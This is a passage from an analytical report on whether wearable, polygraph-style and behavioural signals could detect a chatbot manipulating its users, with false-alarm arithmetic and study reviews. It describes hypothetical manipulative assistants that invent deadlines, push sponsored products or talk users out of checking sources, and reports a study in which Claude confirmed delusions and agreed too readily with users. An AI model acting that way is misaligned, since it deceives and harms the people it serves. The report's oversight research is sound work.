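Unlabelled recordings, which are much easier to collect, helped about as much as eight labels. But accuracy improved for only about 71% of people. When the program could look up only other people's recordings, its accuracy fell to 79%, lower than with no personalisation.

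The jump to 96% is probably inflated. Each window lasted 60 seconds and a new one began every three seconds, so neighbouring windows shared 57 seconds of data. If the 40 labelled windows were spread evenly over a person's 37 minutes of data, every test window would share at least half its data with a labelled one. The labels also came from the same session as the test windows, so the result doesn't show whether they would still help the next day.

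Even the 84% relied on some personal data, because the researchers had already rescaled each person's signals using her own average and standard deviation. They calculated these from her whole recording, including parts that a live alarm would not yet have.

### Labels that nobody can ethically collect

To personalise a stress detector, a researcher needs labelled examples of the user under stress, and can get them by having the user do mental arithmetic for a few minutes. A manipulation detector needs examples of the user being manipulated, as well as examples of the same user in equally lively conversations with an honest chatbot.

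A company that wanted 40 labelled conversations per user, with manipulation in 30% of them (about the share of stress in Simon and Chetouani's data), would have to manipulate each user 12 times. A good test would also need manipulation that mattered to the user, such as pressure over money or loneliness, which could do real harm. Xiao and colleagues consider it impractical, partly for ethical reasons, to collect even ordinary stress data from people with opioid addiction in all their different states.

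Consent doesn't solve the problem, because a customer who agrees to occasional manipulation is forewarned. If the company explains each deception afterwards, as researchers normally do, she will become more suspicious, and her later reactions will be a poor guide to how she responds when she suspects nothing. If the company waits until the end to explain, it has to leave her deceived for weeks.

Customers could instead label their own past conversations, but they would miss any manipulation they hadn't noticed. Arithmetic tests are a harmless way to collect labels, but those labels would only help detect stress, not identify its cause.

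### Who bears the errors?

In the office data, the program labelled 38% of the windows from undisturbed work as stressful. Two of the 21 people had readings near the maximum in every condition, including the calm one. With a live alarm, people like these two would get constant warnings even when the assistant was honest, and might learn to ignore the warnings. If someone reviewed the conversation after each alarm, these users would also lose more privacy than others.

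Two other people's readings fell as the work became more demanding. Debele and colleagues attribute this to poor signals, although balanced accuracy for one of the two was 80%, among the better scores in the study. If the reversal is real, an alarm would be least likely to go off for such people when they were under the most pressure.

Non-responders would also go unprotected, and this would not be visible in the average. Suppose 20% of users were non-responders, and a skin-conductance detector caught none of the manipulated cases among them but 70% among everyone else. Its overall sensitivity would be 56%, which would look like moderate protection for everyone even though one user in five had none. A developer who averaged the signal over all users would also count the non-responders' flat readings as evidence that the model wasn't pressuring them.

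A company could test users at sign-up to find non-responders, for example by playing a sudden noise and checking whether their skin conductance changes. It could then tell non-responders that the alarm won't work for them, and treat missing or implausible data as "unknown" instead of "calm". This would avoid falsely reassuring those users, but they would still need protection that doesn't depend on bodily signals.

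## What does research on the polygraph imply?

Polygraph examiners had to deal with differences between people decades before smartwatches existed. They do this by comparing each person's reactions to different questions. Researchers have studied the polygraph for almost a century, but it measures the liar's reactions rather than the listener's.

### How the tests work

A standard polygraph records breathing with belts around the chest and abdomen, skin conductance with electrodes on two fingers, and blood pressure and pulse with a cuff on the arm. All of these change with arousal, whatever its cause. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an expert review of the evidence, explains that people differ too much for the size of a single reaction to show whether an answer is true, so examiners need a second reaction to compare it with.

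The most widely used polygraph format is the comparison question test. Suppose money has vanished from an office safe. The examiner asks a clerk whether she took it, and also whether she ever stole from someone who trusted her before she turned 18. In a long interview beforehand, the examiner has led her to think that admitting an earlier theft would make her look like the culprit, so she will probably deny it, either lying or feeling unsure of her answer. If she is innocent, the question about her youth should worry her more than the one about the safe. If she took the money, she is lying both times, but the question about the safe is more dangerous to her.

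The concealed information test looks for recognition instead. Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues (2026) give the example of a stolen gold ring in *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*. The examiner presents earrings, a necklace, the ring, a brooch and a bracelet. Only someone who knows what the thief took should react more to the ring, because the body responds automatically to familiar, significant things.

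An innocent person might still react most to the ring by chance, so examiners ask about several details. In their own experiment, Celniak and colleagues asked about four, each hidden among four false alternatives. A person scored two points each time the true detail produced the strongest reaction and one point each time it came second. A score of at least five out of eight counted as guilty. Someone whose reactions were random would reach five about 10% of the time, and the actual test wrongly flagged two of 17 innocent people, or 12%. Examiners can calculate this format's false-alarm rate in advance, a great strength that no detector of manipulation has.

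An older polygraph format compares reactions to accusations with reactions to trivial questions, such as whether today is Friday. But innocent people also have good reason to react more to the accusations. In CREST's *The Polygraph*, a debate from a British security research centre, even the polygraph's defender calls this format very poor. Comparing a watch's readings from a tense conversation with those from an hour of rest has much the same weakness.

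### What an accuracy of 0.86 means

The National Research Council analysed 57 studies, all about specific incidents and most using mock crimes. The median accuracy index was 0.86 for the 52 sets of laboratory data and 0.89 for the seven sets of field data. Concealed information tests did slightly better than comparison question tests, at 0.88 against 0.85, but the difference was not statistically significant.

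The accuracy index is the probability that a randomly chosen liar gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truth-teller. Guessing would give an index of 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1. The polygraph did much better in its own laboratory tests than the driving-simulator detector, which ranked stressful periods correctly in 66% of comparisons and so had an index of 0.66.

If the scores of liars and truth-tellers follow bell curves of equal width, an index of 0.86 means that a threshold with the same error rate for both groups would catch 78% of the liars and clear 78% of the truth-tellers. The index is therefore not the percentage of correct verdicts. A stricter threshold that accused 10% of truth-tellers would catch about 60% of the liars. In the studies with a false-positive rate near 10%, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100%, and the committee could not explain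 most of the variation.

The committee expected the polygraph to perform worse in ordinary use than in the laboratory. Laboratory volunteers take the test soon after a simple mock crime, under uniform conditions and with little to lose. Medical tests also tend to look better in early trials than later, with more varied patients. Higher stakes might help by making guilty people more afraid of exposure, but they also frighten innocent people who expect a false accusation.

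Field studies have a different problem, because researchers often rely on confessions to learn who was guilty. Suppose 100 guilty suspects take a test that is no better than tossing a coin. Fifty fail, the police interrogate them, and 20 confess. The 50 who pass go home. If researchers include only the guilty suspects who confessed, they will find that the test was right about all 20. Real field studies are usually less distorted than this, since another person's confession or other evidence can reveal a mistake, but the bias still makes the test look more accurate than it is.

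### Why the missing theory matters

The National Research Council called the theory behind the polygraph "quite weak". Researchers had attributed liars' physiological reactions to fear of detection, conflict between telling the truth and lying, and emotions that people learn to associate with lying, but had not seriously tested any of these explanations in polygraph examinations. Innocent people can also show these reactions, for example because they belong to a stigmatised group or know that others think they are guilty.

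A test can be useful even if nobody fully understands it, but theory helps to predict whether it will work in a new situation. The National Research Council compares the polygraph with airport X-ray machines. Engineers know how different materials appear in an X-ray image, so they can be fairly confident of finding dangerous objects that nobody has used in a trial. Without such knowledge, an index of 0.86 mainly applies to people like the volunteers, answering questions like the ones in the experiments. Anyone who wants to extend the result to chatbot users needs to explain why their bodies should react in the same way as the volunteers' did.

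### The dispute since 2003

*Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (Iacono and Ben-Shakhar, 2019) reviews the research published after the committee's report and concludes that the quality of research had changed little. It argues that the comparison question test is better than chance, but that the test's error rate is still unknown and its supporters have misrepresented the committee's findings.

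*A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) reaches a much more favourable conclusion from 138 datasets. The average correlation between guilt and the test result was 0.69, counting inconclusive results as halfway between the two verdicts. In 11 studies close to the median, 86% of the conclusive verdicts were correct. However, the test was inconclusive for 18% of innocent people and 10% of guilty ones. If those studies tested about as many innocent people as guilty ones, only about 74% of all tests gave a correct verdict.

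The correlation was higher in field studies (0.76) than in experiments (0.64), which Honts and colleagues take as evidence that laboratory results apply to real investigations. But most field studies relied on confessions to establish guilt, which could also explain the higher correlation. Two that used another method found similar correlations, though critics dispute that method too. The test worked in experiments where nothing depended on the outcome, so fear of punishment can't be essential. Honts and Handler are licensed polygraph examiners who testify as expert witnesses, and they criticise how some agencies use the test. They cite an analysis by Honts in which the FBI's policy of treating inconclusive results as deceptive would expose 83% of innocent people to interrogation.

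Honts and colleagues answer the complaint about theory by saying that doctors have used aspirin since the 1800s without a complete explanation of how it works. This is a fair defence of using the polygraph on people like those in the studies, but a poor argument for using it on different people for a different purpose, just as aspirin's success with headaches wouldn't show that it cures insomnia. Honts and colleagues also point to newer theories based on attention and mental effort. Glomb (2026), in *Toward a New Paradigm in Deception Detection*, argues that the current frameworks mostly label the reactions without predicting them.

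The CREST recording is a debate between Aldert Vrij, a psychologist who studies lie detection, and Don Grubin, a forensic psychiatrist who helped introduce polygraph testing for sex offenders in Britain. Vrij admires the concealed information test, finds the comparison question test less convincing, and thinks least of screening tests, which ask about possible wrongdoing when no particular incident has come to light. Grubin agrees that screening is less accurate than asking about a known incident, but believes it is still about 80% accurate. Vrij replies that no peer-reviewed research supports that figure.

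Both men say the committee's report gives an accuracy of "80–90%" for tests about specific incidents. This figure seems to come from the report's accuracy indexes, half of which fell between 0.81 and 0.91. With the same bell curves and a threshold that gives both groups the same error rate, those indexes correspond to about 73% to 83% correct verdicts.

Grubin defends the polygraph mainly by arguing that testing makes offenders reveal more. When he compared probation areas, he found about five times as many new and relevant disclosures where officers used the polygraph. Vrij objects that the polygraph test comes after the other interviews, and that whatever comes last will tend to produce something new. He also doubts that all the disclosures are true. The National Research Council knew of no evidence that a working polygraph produces more confessions than an inert machine that the examinee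 believes is real.

This benefit would not apply to chatbot users, who have nothing to confess. A company might hesitate to build a manipulative assistant if it thought its customers' watches would reveal the manipulation, but that deterrent would last only as long as the company believed the watches worked.

### Would better sensors change this?

Celniak and colleagues tested whether eye movements could replace the polygraph's sensors. Twenty of their 39 participants committed a mock crime, in which they took a key from a lecturer's jacket, logged into the lecturer's email and copied exam questions. The other 19 knew nothing about it. Everyone then took two concealed information tests, one with a polygraph and one with an eye tracker.

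The eye tracker's program correctly classified 37 of the 39 people (95%). The polygraph correctly classified 30 of 34 (88%), after the examiner excluded five recordings with signs of deliberate interference, such as deep breathing or finger movements. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. If the five excluded recordings are counted as inconclusive, the polygraph correctly classified 77% of all participants. The eye tracker's clearest advantage was therefore that it produced a usable result for everyone.

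The comparison favoured the eye tracker in other ways. Its test covered seven details of the crime instead of four, and showed the true detail alongside the false ones instead of one at a time. The 95% was the best of six results, from three kinds of program each tried with and without a step that selected the most useful measurements. The other five ranged from 64% to 90%. The researchers also tuned the programs' settings on these 39 people and don't describe a separate group for checking the final choice.

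An earlier experiment, *Eye Movements as Indicators of Deception* (2025), had weaker results. Its programs were up to 74% accurate at telling whether people were revealing or hiding which card they had chosen. When people could also pretend to have chosen a different card, accuracy fell to 49%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

Even a perfect version of the eye-tracking test would only show that someone recognises a detail. That is useful when a thief denies having seen an exam paper, but a user who doesn't know that her assistant is misleading her has no concealed knowledge for the test to detect.

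### The liar knows the truth, but the user doesn't

The explanations that researchers have offered for a liar's reactions mostly fail for the person who believes the lie.

| Proposed cause | Liar during a test | User who believes a chatbot's lie |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of detection | Has something to hide | Has nothing to hide |
| Conflict between truth and lie | Holds back the true answer | Doesn't know the true answer |
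| Emotions associated with lying | Is lying | Isn't lying |
| Recognition | Knows the hidden detail | Has never learned it |
| Attention and mental effort | Concentrates on the dangerous question | Concentrates on whatever matters to her, true or false |

If a deceived person's body does react, the reaction must have another cause, such as the unconscious threat response that ten Brinke and colleagues propose. The polygraph's accuracy is not evidence for that response. It also does not set an upper limit on how well sensors could detect that someone is being pressured, since a frightening threat might cause a bigger reaction than lying about a mock theft.

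Examiners also control the situation in ways that an overseer of ordinary conversations can't. They write the questions in advance, discuss them with the subject, and ask the subject to sit still. According to Grubin, a test about one issue typically asks three relevant questions three times each, which gives nine reactions to average. Celniak and colleagues left 15 to 20 seconds between items so that the reactions would not overlap. A chatbot may make a misleading claim only once, in the middle of a paragraph, while the user is moving around.

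An overseer usually doesn't know which claim to examine, so the task is more like screening employees than investigating a known theft. In screening, it is also hard to tell whether an alarm was correct. At the US Department of Energy, 85 of the first 2,000 employees tested had suspicious results, and examiners cleared all 85 after they admitted minor security lapses. The National Research Council points out that these were false alarms if the purpose was to find serious breaches. If any lapse counted, the alarms were correct, but the test had probably missed lapses by many of the employees who passed.

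The same thing could happen with a chatbot. A reviewer who searches a long conversation after an alarm will probably find a pushy sentence or a missing caveat, and may conclude that the sensor was right. To check this, the company would also have to give reviewers conversations without alarms, and not tell them which conversations had triggered one.

### Could an overseer plant comparison items?

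An overseer could try to supply the missing comparison by adding messages to the conversation. Suppose a shopping assistant falsely tells a user that a discount ends tonight. Elsewhere in the conversation, the overseer has the assistant tell her about a similar discount that really does end tonight. The overseer might then take a stronger reaction to the false deadline as a sign of deception.

But the shopper believes both messages, so she has no reason to react to them differently. She lacks the kind of private knowledge that produces the difference in the comparison question test, where the clerk knows whether she took the money. Making the two messages more alike removes other explanations for a difference in the shopper's reactions, such as one product being more exciting, but it also removes any clue to which deadline is false.

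A version of the concealed information test has a similar weakness. After a conversation about novels, the overseer could show the user five titles and check whether she reacts most to the sponsored one. She might, because the assistant talked about it at length, but she would react the same way if an honest assistant had enthusiastically recommended the same book. The test would detect that she remembered the book, which the overseer could probably have learned by asking her.

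Planted items are more promising for detecting pressure, because users can perceive the difference between a threat and a firm but honest warning. An overseer could compare a user's reaction to "you'll regret ignoring me" with her reaction to true bad news of similar importance. Randomising the order of the messages would keep gradual changes during the session from biasing the comparison. But the overseer would need several examples of each kind, and repeated threats from a chatbot would soon be obvious without a sensor.

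This method therefore suits experiments with volunteers better than monitoring live conversations. Planting false threats in customers' conversations would be as hard to justify as manipulating customers to collect training data. Planting only honest messages is more acceptable, but a strong reaction to another part of the conversation could still mean only that the subject was important to the user.

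### When a passed test makes people less careful

Vrij's most serious concern about the polygraph is that when someone passes, an official may conclude that there is nothing to worry about and stop looking. Grubin sees a pass as useful reassurance that managers haven't missed something obvious, though he accepts that the test misses some offenders.

The National Research Council warned that overconfidence in polygraph screening could lead agencies to relax other security measures, such as periodic reinvestigation of staff. The danger is greatest when an agency sets the test to accuse few people, because most guilty people will then pass. In one of the committee's hypothetical examples, eight out of ten spies pass.

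An AI company could make this mistake with a sensor that rarely goes off. Suppose reviewers who read conversations catch 60% of the manipulative ones, and a sensor catches 10% of those the reviewers miss. Together they catch 64%. If the company then halves the number of conversations it reviews, and reviewers catch only 30%, the total drops to 37%. Even if reviewers still caught 55%, users would be slightly worse off than without the sensor.

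Users may also become less vigilant. Someone whose watch is meant to warn her about manipulation may trust the assistant more when it gives no warning, even if the reason is that flattery or a plausible lie has left her calm.

The committee recommended that agencies use a failed polygraph test, if they use one at all, only as a reason to investigate further. It also noted that doctors can often follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, whereas polygraph examiners cannot. An AI company is better placed because it can read the conversation and the assistant's instructions. It could therefore look more closely when users' signals raise an alarm, but it should never reduce its review because they haven't.

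## Can gaze, mouse movement, typing and choices show that someone is being steered?

A company that runs a chatbot rarely knows its users' heart rates, but it can easily record their clicks, pauses, typing and choices, and often stores some of these already. These records are also more closely tied to users' decisions. A log can show that a user bought a phone 40 seconds after the chatbot praised it, whereas data from her watch can show only that something affected her body around that time.

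| Trace | Examples | What it might reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine movements | Mouse speed and path, typing rhythm, touch | Stress, mental effort, indecision |
| Attention | Gaze, reading time, opening sources | What the user has noticed and checked |
| Outcomes | Accepted advice, reversals, length and hour of use | Reliance, regret, tiredness, dependence |

Alt and colleagues propose a research programme, "physio-behavioural security", that would use behavioural and bodily data to understand how people respond when their security is at risk, and to design better protection. In one of their experiments, people created passwords for two websites, and about 30% reused a password. These people looked back and forth between keyboard and screen less often, because they were used to typing the password, and they typed with a different rhythm.

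Behavioural signals can help distinguish remembering a password from inventing one because the two tasks are different. There is often no such difference between taking good advice and taking bad advice, since in both cases the user reads a paragraph and clicks a button.

### Stress in the mouse and keyboard

Stress might change how someone moves a mouse, because it impairs the attention and working memory that people use to plan movements and can increase muscle activity. *Tracking stress via the computer mouse?* (Freihaut, Göritz and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 994 people at their own computers. Before each of four mouse tasks, one group did a hard counting task and believed the researchers were testing their intelligence. The other group did an easier version and believed they were learning computer skills.

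The researchers trained 24 classifiers to tell the groups apart from their mouse movements. The best was right 59% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Only two clearly beat chance after a correction for the number of classifiers, and both used the same slider task.

The counting task caused only mild stress, which made this a difficult test. Reported stress rose more in the high-stress group, but the difference was so small that even a perfect record of each person's change in reported stress would have identified the right group only about 55% of the time. Mouse movements might reveal stronger stress, but they also failed to predict how pleasant or excited individual participants felt, whichever group they were in.

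Typing gave similar results. *Does Peoples’ Keyboard Typing Reflect Their Stress Level?* describes a laboratory experiment with 53 people and an online one with 924. A few typing features were related to stress, but not consistently across the two experiments.

Results from ordinary work are no better. Banholzer, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2021) studied employees at a large business and reported in *Computer Mouse Movements as an Indicator of Work Stress* that stress changed the balance between speed and accuracy in their mouse movements. Freihaut and Göritz (2024) reanalysed the data in *Show me how you use your mouse* and could not reliably predict stress in recordings that had not been used to train their program. The association could still be real but too weak to show whether a particular person is stressed at a given time.

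Freihaut and Göritz also collected 10,760 recordings from 179 people over 14 days, using an app that once an hour recorded their mouse movements and asked how they felt. A program given only the identity of the person in each recording could explain 52% of the variation in how calm or excited people felt, because some people are usually calmer than others. Adding the mouse data reduced this to 44%, probably because the program fitted random patterns that didn't recur. The participants were mostly calm and content, so there was little stress to detect. The study also didn't test how mouse movements change just after an upsetting event, which would be closer to receiving a threatening message from a chatbot.

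Researchers at ETH Zurich had better results in a laboratory, where 90 people did realistic office tasks. Swissinfo's *Swiss model detects stress from how we click and type* reports that stressed people moved the pointer more often and less precisely, and made more typing mistakes. In *An interpretable machine learning approach to multimodal stress detection*, the mouse and keyboard data predicted perceived stress levels with an average F1 score of 0.625. The researchers suggest that such data may work better in offices than heart-rate variability.

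The group then studied 36 office workers for eight weeks in *One does not fit all* (Naegelin, Weibel and colleagues, 2025). When models were tested on people left out of the training data, the correlation between predicted and reported stress was only 0.078. Personal models using mouse and keyboard data reached 0.188, and 0.296 after the researchers optimised the choice of program and measurements. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 9% of the variation in reported stress.

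Mouse paths may be better at showing indecision. Someone torn between two options may move the cursor toward one before clicking the other. *Predicting respondent difficulty in web surveys* (2020) cites an experiment on self-control in which the curvature of people's mouse paths predicted whether they later chose healthy or unhealthy food, while their response times did not.

Dechant, Poeller and colleagues looked for signs of trust in mouse movements (*Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics*, 2023). In their study, 146 people judged whether tweets were offensive while an AI suggested an answer. Some features of the mouse path were related to trust and confidence, but the researchers doubt that these features explain enough to be useful on their own.

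Indecision would be a poor sign of manipulation. A user may hesitate between two good hotels without being steered, and a user who has heard only about the sponsored hotel may click on it straight away.

### What people look at

In the phishing experiment that Alt and colleagues describe, participants played an employee of an IT company and sorted emails into folders while webcams tracked their gaze. One folder was for spam, so participants could infer that some emails were probably suspicious. Chatbot users don't usually get a hint like this, so their gaze may be less informative.

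Gaze shows more reliably whether someone looked at something than what they thought about it. EyeBit, a browser extension that Alt and colleagues mention, disables a web page's input boxes until the user has looked at the page's address. Checking where users look could also help identify deceptive interface designs, such as a bright "Accept" button next to a barely visible "Decline". If many users never look at "Decline", the design may be hiding it. But some of them may have already wanted to accept, and a user can look at a false web address without noticing an extra letter in it.

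Wu (2024), in *Investigating the physiological basis of susceptibility to human and AI-generated fake news*, recorded gaze and heart rate while people evaluated 16 news articles. The aim was to predict from these data whether an article was true or fake, and whether a human or an AI had written it. With only 16 articles, a program could learn how people read those particular texts, the same risk as in the experiment with climate claims. Detecting AI authorship wouldn't be enough to detect manipulation, because an AI can write an accurate article.

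### Using skin and mouse data to offer help

Gaze and mouse data can at least reflect pressure quickly. In *Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load* (Liu, Chiossi and colleagues, 2026), 29 people answered easy and difficult questions, sometimes with a 15-second countdown. Difficulty and time pressure produced distinct patterns in mouse, gaze, heart and skin data within 20 seconds. That is fast enough to use during a conversation, but the pattern could be the same whether a deadline was real or the AI had invented it.

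Some of the same researchers built a system that acts on such signals (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026, *Sensing What Surveys Miss*). It recorded skin conductance and mouse movements while 32 people answered general-knowledge questions. When its estimate of a person's mental overload passed a threshold, it offered an explanation written by a language model.

The threshold changed after every question. It fell when the user answered wrongly without help, so that the system would offer help sooner, and rose when the user declined help and then answered correctly. For comparison, each participant also answered a set of questions with these adjustments reversed and another with random adjustments.

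| Threshold adjustment | Correctly judged whether help was needed | Correct answers | Offers accepted, out of 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 61% | 62% | 9.8 |
| Random | 48% | 55% | 6.8 |
| Reversed | 43% | 51% | 6.0 |

The paper's abstract reports a 21% improvement in accuracy for the normal version over an initial calibration round, in which people answered 41% of the questions correctly. The normal version's gain over random adjustment was seven percentage points.

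These results don't show that the sensors helped. All three versions used the same sensors, and the adjustments depended on people's answers and their responses to earlier offers. A system with the same rules but no sensors might have done as well. People also accepted more help with the normal version, which could explain their better scores.

The system was not very selective either. It offered help on about 70% of questions and missed roughly a fifth of the times people said they needed it. Together with the 61% accuracy, these figures imply that people needed help on about 55% of questions, so always offering help would have been right almost as often. They also imply that the system offered help on about 60% of the questions where people didn't need it.

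Users can ignore an unnecessary offer of help, so these errors do little harm, but a false warning of manipulation could make users distrust an honest assistant. A manipulation detector would also be harder to improve in this way. Survey questions have correct answers that the system can learn from straight away, whereas a chatbot company doesn't usually find out after each reply whether it has manipulated the user.

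### Customers coached by a scammer

Banks have a similar problem when a criminal phones a customer, pretends to work for her bank and persuades her to transfer money. She passes the bank's identity checks because she logs in with her own password on her own phone. Some banks therefore look for signs that someone else is directing her, such as hesitation, unusual navigation or a phone call during the payment.

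A customer following a scammer's instructions in a banking app may pause while she listens, visit parts of the app she has never used, and enter an unfamiliar account number as the caller reads it out. The active call is an especially useful clue because it may be the scam itself, rather than a bodily reaction to it. But a customer may also pause because she is paying a builder for the first time, or be on the phone because her son is helping her. A scammer can also avoid this clue by telling her to hang up before she opens the app.

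Banks use these clues, but that doesn't show how accurate the clues are. An independent evaluation would need to count both the scams the bank missed and the honest payments it delayed. A figure for the amount of fraud prevented would not provide either count. Missed scams are hard to count because some victims never report them, and it may also be hard to establish whether a blocked payment was part of a scam.

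Even a very accurate system for detecting bank scams might not work for chatbots. A scammer's instructions interrupt what the customer is doing in the app, whereas a chatbot's manipulation is part of the conversation the user came for. Users pause to read a chatbot's replies whether or not they are honest, so a pause alone doesn't indicate manipulation. Banks also learn about many of the scams they missed when customers discover that money is missing. A user whose assistant steered her to a worse novel has no such loss to discover, so she has no reason to report it.

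### Relying too much on AI advice

Over-reliance on AI means accepting its advice when the advice is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests looking at how often people open an AI's sources and ask follow-up questions, because a user who relies heavily on the AI but does little checking may be over-relying on it.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for behavioural signs of over-reliance in recordings of 77 people working with a chatbot. The participants ranked survival equipment, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and instructed it to defend them. They measured over-reliance by how much these errors affected each person's final work.

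People who over-relied on the chatbot while planning the trip typically copied and pasted text five or six times a minute, often taking whole paragraphs, and didn't edit it. More careful users pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text. In the article and trip tasks, some careful users also read the task page before using the chatbot.

In the ranking task, some over-reliant users switched between the chatbot and their list three or four times in ten seconds, apparently copying its ranking item by item. More careful users tended to read the chatbot's answer once and then complete several rankings themselves.

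Nine people showed another pattern associated with over-reliance. They paused for a long time on the task page, then typed and deleted text in the chat window. The researchers interpret this as doubt, and some participants did describe challenging the chatbot. One said "it convinced me". A detector that counted hesitation as healthy scepticism would misclassify cases like this, in which the person notices a problem but doesn't resist.

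These patterns are not a working detector, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model. They cut the recordings into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and gave every window the person's over-reliance score for the whole task, so a pattern doesn't show when someone accepted a false claim. Their automatic analysis found 154 clusters of behaviour, of which 18 met their quality criteria and had unusually high or low over-reliance.

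The researchers also list other explanations for the same behaviour. A user may copy text quickly because she has only 15 minutes, finds the task difficult, doesn't care about the result or doesn't know that chatbots make mistakes. Every participant used a misleading chatbot, so the study compares careful users with careless ones and has no honest chatbot for comparison. Someone who pasted accurate paragraphs without checking them would produce much the same data.

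Mild responses make more sense than accusations when the evidence is this weak. For example, Liu, Zhou and colleagues suggest highlighting names and numbers when a user pastes a chatbot's text, to encourage her to check them. This would be useful even if the errors were accidental, and only a minor annoyance if there were none.

Session length and time of day are harder to interpret. Alt and colleagues note that criminals often send phishing emails near the end of the working day, when people are tired. A chatbot company might look more closely at major decisions that users make late at night or after hours of conversation. But a user may also talk to a chatbot for hours at night because they work shifts, have an exam in the morning or are enjoying a story.

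### Four seconds and an unopened source

Suppose Maya asks a chatbot where to put her savings. It recommends an account in a 120-word reply that links to the bank's terms. She clicks "Open account" after four seconds and never opens the link. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, she has read only about 16 words.

| Possible explanation | Innocent or troubling | Further trace that would help |
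|---|---|---|
| She had already chosen this account | Innocent | Earlier visits to the bank's page |
| She has often checked this assistant and found it right | Innocent | Frequent source checks in the past that confirmed its advice |
| She is in a hurry for her own reasons | Innocent | Similar haste in unrelated tasks that day |
| She clicked by accident | Innocent | Leaving the application page immediately |
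| The reply invented a deadline | Troubling | Slower decisions when replies mention no deadline |
| The assistant talked her out of checking | Troubling | Source checks that stop after it vouches for itself |
| She had doubts but gave up | Troubling | Earlier objections to the same recommendation |
| She doesn't know that chatbots make mistakes | Troubling | No source checks, even for important decisions |
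| She was too tired to think it through | Troubling | A late hour, a long session and a reversal the next day |

The further traces can be misleading too. Maya may have read the bank's terms on another device, leaving no record with the chatbot company. She may reverse her decision because she has lost her job, not because she regrets following the advice. More than one explanation may be true at once, since someone already in a hurry is an easy target for a false deadline. Collecting enough of her history to tell the explanations apart would reveal a lot about her, and typing rhythm alone can help identify a person.

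A reviewer would often learn more by checking the source than by studying Maya's behaviour. If the chatbot said the account pays 4% and it actually pays 2%, the reply was misleading no matter how long she spent reading it. If the reply was accurate and the account suits her, spending four seconds on it did her no harm.

### Deserved and undeserved trust

Checking every recommendation from a reliable assistant would waste much of the time the assistant saves. If Maya has checked 50 recommendations and found them all correct, it is reasonable for her to accept the next one quickly. But a manipulative assistant could give her 50 good recommendations and then a sponsored one. Her behaviour would be the same in both cases, because she would have the same reasons to trust the assistant.

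Choices are more informative when an overseer can compare groups of users. In the bookshop experiment, the share of readers who chose a sponsored book was nearly twice as high with the chatbot that concealed its intent as with the search page. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so the difference couldn't be due to those books being better. With a difference this large, about 100 readers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

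A company could run a similar test by randomly assigning some users to an assistant with neutral instructions and comparing their choices with other users'. It would not need to know what any individual was thinking, but it would need to know which choices to count. That is easier for a list of sponsored books than for advice about whether to leave a job or trust a friend. A higher rate of some choice would show that the assistant influenced people, but not that it manipulated them, so the company would still have to examine what the assistant told people and why.

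## How many alarms would be true, and do other monitors do better?

Comparing groups can show that an assistant influences people, but a live alarm has to be right about each conversation. Most conversations are probably harmless, so a detector that seems fairly accurate could still raise hundreds of false alarms for every true one. Agencies that use polygraphs to screen staff for spies have the same problem.

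### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council illustrated the problem with a hypothetical agency of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than it thought polygraph screening could reach in practice. The agency can make the test sensitive or strict.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Share of failures who are spies |
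|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

With the sensitive setting, investigators would have to clear about 200 loyal employees for every spy they caught. The strict setting would wrongly flag very few loyal employees, but it would miss eight spies.

### The same sum for conversations

Suppose an overseer monitors 10,000 conversations, ten of them manipulative, with a detector that has 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Some wearable stress detectors do about this well on new people, and manipulation is harder to detect than stress. The detector would catch seven of the ten manipulative conversations but also flag 2,997 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 429 would be true.

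Raising the specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to about 100. If the detector still caught seven manipulative conversations, one alarm in 15 would be true, and reviewers could reasonably check them all. But the overseer can't achieve this just by moving the threshold. If the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width, its sensitivity falls to about 10% at 99% specificity, so it catches only one of the ten manipulative conversations. Catching seven at that specificity would take a detector with an accuracy index of about 0.98, compared with 0.77 for this one.

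A live alarm also checks each conversation many times. If it checks 20 windows of data, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, then 64% of harmless conversations (1 − 0.95²⁰) will produce at least one false alarm. Reducing that to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per window. In practice, errors tend to cluster in people with unusual readings, so fewer conversations would have false alarms.

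### How common is manipulation in real conversations?

The base rate of one in 1,000 was an assumption, but a large study of real conversations found a similar rate for a related problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The aim was to find conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgments or take over personal decisions. In 0.076% of conversations, the potential to distort beliefs was severe, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief. Anthropic puts the overall rate of severe cases at roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, depending on the subject.

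The categories behind these figures describe what a conversation could do to the user, whether or not the assistant had a hidden aim, so the figures are not rates of manipulation. The most common way assistants distorted beliefs was by agreeing too readily with what users already thought, often when users had asked for confirmation.

The figures are also uncertain, partly because the classifier has its own base-rate problem. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing. If the classifier wrongly labelled just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The method could also miss cases, because the initial screening discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations and users don't always return to say what happened.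 Sharma and colleagues caution against treating the rates as precise.

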